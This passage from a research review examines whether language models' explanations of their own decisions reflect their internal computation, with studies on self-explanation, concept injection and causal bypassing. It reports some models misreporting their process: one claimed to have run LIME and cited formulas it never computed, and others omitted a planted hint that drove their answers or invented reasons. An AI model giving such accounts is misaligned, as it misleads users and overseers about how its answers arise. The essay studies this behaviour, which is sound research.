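- Predict an intervention. The explainer writes whether and how the output would change if activations from another prompt replaced those at a given place in the network.
- Identify a decisive input. The explainer writes whether and how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "the answer is B".

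The feature scores below are a judge model's ratings out of 100, and the others are percentages of exactly correct explanations:

| Task and model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 74.1 (Llama 3.1 70B), 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Interventions on Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Interventions on Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3 8B) |
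| Hints given to Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Hints given to Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3 8B) |

Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each explained itself better than the other model explained it, so one model's greater general ability can't explain the results alone. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B also described the small model's features less well than the small model did, although the two tied on another measure of description quality.

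The larger model was at a disadvantage partly because the small model's vectors were in a different format from its own. The larger model's vectors are twice as long, so the researchers had to train a translation between the two. The judge's rating was 63.9 when that translation started from random values, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained it to align the two models' activations.

Closely related models explained a model's features at least as well as the model itself did. Llama 3 8B, which has the same architecture as Llama 3.1 8B and very similar training, scored 77.0 on that model's features, statistically tied with Llama 3.1 8B's own score of 76.2. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B described the base version's features better than the base version did (57 against 43). Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more closely their activations resembled those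 of the model they explained. The advantage of self-explanation therefore seems to come mainly from similarity, which is greatest when a model explains itself.

Much of the advantage on the intervention task did not come from reading activations. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B without access to the inserted activation, it still scored 59.9, higher than Llama 3.1 8B scored with access. Qwen probably did well through self-simulation, by predicting how a model like itself would respond to the prompt.

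Before it was trained to explain itself, Qwen3 8B explained only 5% of interventions and 9% of hint cases correctly. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about two-thirds. The hint results support the view that ordinary training had done little to connect explanations to what drives an answer, and that further training can connect them.

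### Nearly identical models as outsiders

Similarity is the main concern of Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They compared two ways of finding out which of two sentences a model prefers, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The direct way uses the probabilities that the model gives the sentences:

Δdirect = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

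The other way asks the model which sentence is better English and compares the probabilities of its two possible replies:

Δasked = log *P*(reply "sentence 1") − log *P*(reply "sentence 2")

The researchers averaged the second measure over both orders of presentation. They then correlated model A's Δasked with model B's Δdirect for every pairing of 21 open models, including each model with itself. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Some of the models were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

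A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once the researchers controlled for similarity, the replies matched the model's own probabilities slightly worse than expected. The same pattern appeared when models chose the better next word in news articles, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. Song and colleagues argue that *Looking Inward* did not control for similarity between models.

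The grammar test could hardly have shown a self-advantage, because the correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's replies and its probabilities both usually favored the grammatical sentence, but on the 294 pairs where models disagreed, the two were only weakly related. This weak relationship is better evidence for partly separate processes than the missing self-advantage is. A model seems to use different knowledge to judge a sentence than to predict one. Still, these models had not been trained to report their own probabilities, and Li and colleagues found a clear self-advantage only after training.

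### What an outsider can infer from the text

Sampling temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* uses a lenient standard, under which Gemini was introspecting when it correctly estimated its own temperature from text it had just written. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested such estimates more widely in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own text than on another model's. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model that has to write a "factual" sentence usually reports a low temperature, whatever the real setting, because it bases the report on the style of the text, which any reader can see.

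Temperature is a hard test of introspection because the program applies it after the network's last layer. A model's failure to report its temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether it can report decisions that the network itself computes.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in studies of internal states. In one design, researchers sort a model's activations into two classes, show the model some texts labelled by class, and have it predict the class of new texts. Simple classifiers that saw only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models or better, which suggests that the task doesn't require access to the model's later activations. In a variant where the labels no longer followed the meaning of the texts, the models did little better than always guessing the more common class.

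In another study, Llama 3 70B had to predict how strongly its knowledge of a fact, such as the capital of France, held up internally against a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. It was right 46% of the time when choosing among three levels. Classifiers that saw only the key words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50%.

Cues in the input can't explain the results of the explanation swap, since the models on both sides are given the same case. Singh and colleagues did not examine that experiment, but it would not meet their further requirement that, for introspection in the strong sense, a model must also represent something about its own states, such as that it guessed. A model also uses its own activations when it classifies a review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They accept that self-simulation would pass a test of privileged access, but it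 would not meet the requirement that the model represent its own states.

An answer and its explanation can share an origin without meeting that standard. If the same internal estimate of a patient's risk caused both a model's diagnosis and its explanation, the two would share a cause even if the model didn't represent that it had made the estimate.

### Outsiders that can experiment

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared models' explanations of their own decisions with those produced by programs that run experiments on the models. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, records for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 describe different cameras. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B made such decisions on ten datasets, scored how much each field or word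 had contributed, and proposed a change to the records that would reverse each decision. The programs use perturbation methods, which produce the same kinds of explanation by altering the records many times and recording when the model's decision changes.

To check the scores, the researchers removed the features scored as most important, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and measured how well the model still performed. If the scores are right, performance falls sharply early on, so the area under the performance curve is small. This area was between 0.13 and 0.32 for self-explanations and below 0.1 for perturbation methods. Of the changes that models proposed to whole fields, 63% to 81% reversed the decision, compared with 82% to 100% for perturbation methods.

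The test favored the perturbation methods because they search for the changes it measures. One of them copies values from another record until the decision flips, so its perfect score on reversals is unsurprising. The perturbation methods also need many more calls to the model. Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection as obtaining information more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The entity-resolution study did not compare the models with a third party that used so little computation, such as another language model guessing at the explanation, so it does not show that the models lacked privileged access. It does show that developers who can run experiments shouldn't rely on self-explanations.

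The self-explanations were still useful for choosing which features to alter. Using them this way, the researchers got explanations nearly as good as those from the full search, with up to ten times less computation. Another model's guesses might have worked as well, but the researchers did not test this.

Teofili and colleagues also asked each model how it had arrived at its scores, and collected 20 replies from each. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb based on where the records differed, and wrote that it had not run a formal algorithm. ChatGPT-5 most often claimed to have run LIME, a standard perturbation method, and supplied its formulas. LIME needs many separate queries, which the model had not made, and several of its replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama's account changed from record to record. Claude's answer is the most believable, but it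 could still be a confabulation, however consistent, because the researchers did not check it against the model's activations.

### Evidence that each side would accept

Much of the disagreement is about which outside explainer a model has to beat. Li and colleagues say a model has privileged access if, when trained to explain itself, it does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* adds that the outsider must have equal resources for training and computation, and access to the model's inputs and outputs. Song, Mahowald and Hu would want the model to beat an outsider with nearly the same internal knowledge. Singh and colleagues would also want evidence from inside the network that a distinct process represents the model's own states, and experiments in which that process and ordinary processing would lead to different reports.

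The trained explainers meet the standard that Li and colleagues set when the other model is from a different family, but not when it is closely related. The explanation swap has not yet been tested with a closely related model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. It also cites a study in which tools for reading a model's activations did not improve predictions of its behaviour over transcripts alone.

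Comparing a model's explanations with those of a nearly identical model may be too demanding a test. If both models weigh age and chest pain in the same way, a grounded explanation from either will predict the answers of both, so a tie would not show that the explanations were ungrounded. A model from another family is too easy to beat, because the first model's answers and explanations share a training history even if they share no mechanism.

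One solution is to train two copies of the same model to follow different rules, so that one gives more weight to age and the other to cholesterol, without training either to explain its decisions. Each copy would then explain cases on which both give the same answer. The copies would share their style and general knowledge, so if each explained its own decisions better than the other copy explained them, the difference would have to come from the new rule.

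Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that partly addresses this question. Models learned to make choices using randomly generated weights, and then reported those weights accurately. Neither cues in the input nor general knowledge could have revealed the weights. But the models may have recalled a stored fact about their own preferences without observing any particular decision. Ruling that out would require a test like the one proposed for 36 + 59, which changes how the model reaches a single answer.

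## Whether decisions and self-reports use the same components

Comparing a model with outside explainers can show how much its explanations reveal, but not where in the network they come from. To learn where they come from, researchers have to find the components that produce a decision and those that produce the model's explanation of it, then test whether changing the cause of the decision also changes the explanation.

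### Early tests for a link

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) fine-tuned T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model, to answer a question and then write a reason. They noted that a large network might learn to do both tasks well without sharing any information between them, so they looked for indirect signs of a connection.

Researchers added random noise to the vectors for a model's input words. If the noise ruined the answers but left the reasons intact, or the reverse, the two would be unlikely to depend on closely linked mechanisms. One question asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. Up to a noise variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave a fitting reason. At 20, it gave a garbled answer and the reason "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the dataset that included this question,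 accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the quality of the reasons was lowest at 20.

The researchers also identified the input words that most influenced the answers, masked them and retrained the model. This damaged the reasons more than masking random words did. Masking the words that most influenced the reasons damaged the answers too.

Two separate networks given the same question could pass both tests, because noise in the question would impair both and both would depend on its key words. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanations.

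Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, made the comparison inside the network. They replaced a few words in a question so that the correct answer changed. Then they copied the vector at one layer and position from the original run into the altered run and recorded how far this restored the original output, a method known as activation patching. Repeating it for every layer and position produced one map of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. They compared the maps by cosine similarity:

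cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Across six Gemma 2 models and three datasets, the scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51, and every chat model scored higher than the base model it came from. The maps usually matched more closely on which words mattered than on which layers did. As in the earlier tests, some of the match probably arises because every effect starts at the replaced words, which both the answer and the explanation depend on.

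### Giving a model hidden preferences

Atkinson and colleagues knew what caused their model's decisions because they had created the cause themselves, using a set-up that Plunkett and colleagues had developed with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They defined 100 characters who choose between products, such as Gregor Samsa, who chooses between washing machines. Each character has a hidden preference for each of the product's five attributes, such as noise or price, expressed as a random weight between −100 and 100.

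A character's utility for a product *x* is

*U*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*i*) × (*x*(*i*) − min(*i*)) / (max(*i*) − min(*i*)), summed over the five attributes

where *p*(*i*) is the weight of attribute *i* and the fraction puts the attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that two machines differ only in noise and price, and that the character gives these weights of −80 and +100. Machine A is at 0.2 on the noise scale and 0.3 on the price scale, and machine B is at 0.6 and 0.9. A scores −80 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.3 = 14, while B scores −80 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.9 = 42. The model therefore has to learn to choose B, although it is louder and more expensive.

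The training examples contain only the products and the right choice, never the weights. After training, the researchers inferred the model's actual weights, *p̂*, from its choices. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute and averaged its replies to get the reported weights, *p̃*. The model therefore couldn't work out its report from choices it had just made. The two measures are correlations:

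decision performance = corr(*p̂*, *p*)

faithfulness = corr(*p̂*, *p̃*)

A model that has learned the wrong preferences can still describe them faithfully, because faithfulness measures how well its report matches its behaviour rather than the target preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B using an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Between 1,000 and 3,000 training steps, decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92, and the faithfulness of the model's self-reports rose from about 0.25 to 0.83. The model had received no training on self-reports, so learning to choose eventually improved them too.

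This did not happen in the smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to choose about equally well. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to contradict their choices. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

When the 32B model reasoned in writing before it replied, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, even at the stage where its direct reports were poor. Perhaps the model already had the information but could not use it in a direct report. It might also have used the written reasoning to imagine choices and infer its preferences from them. The result comes from a single training run.

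### Where the preferences are stored

Atkinson and colleagues suspected that faithfulness depended on where training had stored the preferences. They removed the adapter from progressively more layers and recorded the point at which the model's choices and reports changed. The changes came five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one. The researchers suggest that the preferences have to be stored early enough for the model's existing verbal-report mechanisms to use them. This fits the layer limit on what information a report can use.

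The researchers tested this idea on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, whose reports had been unfaithful when they trained all its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more faithful. Training only later layers left faithfulness at about zero or below, so the improvement didn't come just from training fewer weights. This is the study's strongest causal evidence, because the researchers changed where the preferences were stored and the faithfulness of the reports changed as a result.

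### Attribution patching

The researchers then measured whether the same components mattered to choices and reports. Activation patching would need a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a very small change in each component:

effect of component *c* ≈ *δ*(*c*) × ∂*L*/∂*δ*(*c*)

Here *δ*(*c*) is what the component adds to the computation, and *L* measures how far the output is from that of the complete model. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so Atkinson and colleagues turned the adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps and averaged the estimates. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of effects.

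Each of 32 pairs of small adapters was trained on one new character. One adapter in each pair modified the faithful checkpoint, and the other modified the unfaithful one. All 64 resulting models made good choices.

| | Faithful models | Unfaithful models |
|---|---|---|
| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |
| Average similarity of effects | 0.34 | 0.08 |
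| Standard deviation of similarity | 0.26 | 0.10 |

To check these estimates, the researchers ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The two groups' scores overlap, so similarity can't reliably classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues still regard high similarity as sufficient evidence of faithfulness. That conclusion seems too strong, because every faithful model used the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one used the earlier, and the checkpoints may differ in other ways that affect the score. When the researchers compared 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only about 0.2, with a confidence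 interval that barely excluded zero.

The set-up is also simple, with small adapters and preferences that are added together. In Gemma 4 31B, the researchers again found that the faithful model stored preferences in earlier layers, but its faithfulness did not lag behind its decision performance during training. As in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, the models may have reported a stored preference without using the computation behind any particular choice.

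### Causal bypassing

The usual way to test whether a report is grounded is to change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out a flaw in this method. The experimenter hopes for the causal chain

intervention → internal state → report

but the intervention might affect the state and the report separately. They call this causal bypassing. For example, training on Gregor Samsa's choices could make the model favour quiet machines and also teach it, as a separate fact, that he likes quiet. Its report would be accurate, and would change whenever the training changed, without depending on the preference that drives the choices. The component overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found makes this less likely but can't exclude it, since one weight matrix can store both.

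Tests with planted hints have the same problem. A model might mention a hint because the hint is in the prompt, even if it doesn't detect the hint's influence on its answer.

To avoid bypassing, an experimenter needs an intervention that could plausibly produce an accurate report only through the changed state. Morris and Plunkett knew of only one experiment that met this condition, and it did so for only one of its two questions to the model.

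### Concept injection

In that experiment, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model could detect a concept added to its activations. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector to the model's residual stream while it read the question and replied. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

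Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Successful replies often included details, such as that the thought was "overly intense", which the experiment could not check and the model may have confabulated.

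Naming the injected concept is weak evidence of grounding, because injecting a vector for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" anyway. Detecting the injection is better evidence, because the vector has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected.

Still, a commenter on Morris and Plunkett's essay described a way in which even detection might bypass the state. The vector might make the model more likely to write about bread, and the model might claim to detect an injection because this lets it mention bread. Lindsey therefore added to the prompt that if the model detected nothing, it should tell him about a concept of its choice. The model could now mention bread either way, and the detection rate was still 18%.

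### How models detect an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injected vectors. "Gate" features make the model answer no by default when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Many other features, called evidence carriers, respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates, letting the model answer yes. Returning the most important gates to their normal activity cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, it still named the concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% when the gates were left alone. Noticing an injection and identifying its content therefore rely largely on different components.

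The ability to detect injections came from the later stages of training. Before those stages, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, detection became reliable after preference training but not after training on example responses.

Training can also hide a model's ability to report its internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma may have learned to deny having thoughts or internal states. A model's failure to report a state is therefore poor evidence that it can't access that state.

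Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, removed two other sources of doubt, models' bias towards answering yes and the need for a judge model. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, and the model had to give that position's label or answer "none". Three models were right in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. However, the trials used only the concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported an injection in 37% of trials without one.

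One group of attention heads affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead. Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much to detection. The difference may arise because locating an injection, like explaining an earlier answer, requires the model to fetch information from an earlier position.

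Not every injected state produces a report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour and could still be read at the point where the model formed its answer. Only one of the researchers' ways of asking about the state produced more reports of it than matched controls did, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points. Yet the researchers could train the model to name the state without error, which suggests that the information was available to the untrained model but hardly used in its reports.

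*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) concludes from the recent studies that how well models introspect depends on the task and on how researchers intervene. Together, the studies make a good case that models can give grounded reports about some artificial disturbances. But the circuit that Macar and colleagues found responds to activity that doesn't fit its context, and a model's reason for an ordinary answer usually does fit, so detecting such disturbances may have little in common with explaining decisions.

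### Teaching explanations to follow behaviour

Li and colleagues found that training can connect a model's explanations to what drives its answers. *Introspective Coupling* tested, mainly with Qwen3-8B, whether such explanations keep up when the model's behaviour changes. One task was much like theirs, with the model predicting how its answer would change without a hint. The researchers recorded the correct explanations before training began. The training minimised

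loss = −log *p*(recorded explanation) + *λ* × (change in the model's answers)

where the last part discourages the model's answers from drifting away from those it gave at the start. The answers drifted slightly anyway, which made some of the recorded explanations wrong for the model as it had become. In those cases, when the trained model's explanation matched one version or the other, it usually matched its current behaviour. The share was 79% for the hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for decisions about whether to refuse a request.

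The researchers also copied activations between pairs of questions and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions. Some correlation would arise even with separate mechanisms, because both outputs depend on the same question, so a more informative comparison is with a model trained without the limit on drift, which had a correlation of 0.527. That model's explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

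The model's explanations also extended to behaviour it had learned elsewhere. The researchers trained it to explain its answers to ordinary questions while also training it to answer nonsense questions, with no explanations for those answers. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of the nonsense questions and 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers could predict them only at chance.

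The cause of this coupling is less clear. When the researchers replaced some labels with random errors, about 70% of the labels had to match the model's current behaviour for the training to work. But training also worked with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions, although the explanations became less accurate.

These results are strong evidence that training can connect explanations to behaviour, at least when the explanation is about one known cue. They do not show that the model uses its earlier answer to produce the explanation, because it may be simulating what it would answer without the hint. In that case, the answer and the explanation would share components, but the explanation would describe a new computation.

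### Holding the answer fixed

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the test suggested for 36 + 59, which alters the computation but not the printed answer. He asked Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and give the word that came to mind, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the reply an accident. If he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the vector for a word unrelated to the reply had less effect, and injecting the one for "bread" only after the reply did not make the model less likely to call it an accident.

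The printed text was the same in each case, so the model's account of its intention depended on its earlier internal state. But the model may have been judging whether "bread" fitted the altered context rather than recalling an intention. It also invented reasons for having thought of bread, so a report based partly on the model's internal state can still include an invented explanation.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied the idea to answers with a known cause. Each question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often as a result. The explanations mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% for the other. A model might use information without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh kept the wrong answer fixed, edited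 the internal direction that represented the expert's choice, and measured whether the start of the explanation changed.

The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, where it exceeded that of a random direction with similar geometry. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction in the same way to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, and this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was negligible. A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed on one measure, but its edits differed in size from the control edits. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the fixed answer, so the effect could reflect either change.

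Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments have not established a causal link. This caution is justified because the sentence about the expert remained in the prompt, so the model could read it again while explaining. In two of the models, the edits were also at layer 2 or 3, where the option is easiest to read from the activations but the model has probably not decided anything yet.

### A decisive test for an ordinary question

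An ordinary question contains no injected concept or planted hint. Suppose a user lists the prices and weights of two laptops and asks which to buy, and laptop B is both cheaper and lighter. Either fact would be enough reason to choose B, so we can't tell from the answer "B" which one led the model to choose it.

An experimenter could control the reason for the model's choice by restricting what it can attend to as it answers. In one condition, the positions between the list and the answer can't attend to the weights, so the choice has to rest on price. In the other, they can't attend to the prices. In both, the prices and weights can't attend to each other, since the vectors for one could otherwise carry information about the other. The experimenter keeps only trials in which the model answers "B", then removes these restrictions and asks which consideration mattered most to its choice.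 The model can now attend to the whole list, and the text is identical in both conditions, so only the vectors it stored while answering can make the explanations differ systematically.

The experimenter also has to confirm that the block changes the cause of the choice. On other questions, where the cheaper laptop is heavier, blocking the weights should make the model choose the cheaper one, and blocking the prices should make it choose the lighter one. The result of interest is then

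shift = *P*(model names price, weights blocked) − *P*(model names price, prices blocked)

Suppose the model names price in 70% of explanations when its choice was based on price and in 40% when it was based on weight, a shift of 30 percentage points. Some of this shift could be bypassing, because stored information about price might make the model write about price whatever it is asked. To check, the experimenter repeats the test but asks for one advantage of laptop B instead of an explanation of the choice. If the shift is then 10 points, the other 20 are specific to explaining the choice. Blocking irrelevant details of the same length, such as the laptops' colours, would show how much any disturbance changes the explanations.

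| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Separate origins | The model names price about equally often in both conditions, guided by what usually matters to people who buy laptops. |
| Shared cause | The model names price more often when price decided the choice, though it may leave out part of the reason. |
| One noisy process, with explanation the harder task | The shift is small and irregular, but grows when the model only has to choose between "price" and "weight". |

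If the shift were the same size for both questions, the result would still support the shared-cause view, because the vectors that produced the answer would also be influencing what the model wrote about the laptops. It would not show that the model was reporting on its decision.

If there were no shift, the vectors might not contain the information, or the model might not use it. To find out which, the experimenter could train a copy of the model to name the fact that decided its choice, keeping the prompt and the printed answer the same in both conditions. If the copy succeeded on new questions, the information must have been available, and the original model explained its choice without using it. If the copy failed, the experimenter could repeat the test with the block limited to early or late layers, to see whether the reason formed too late for the explanation to use.
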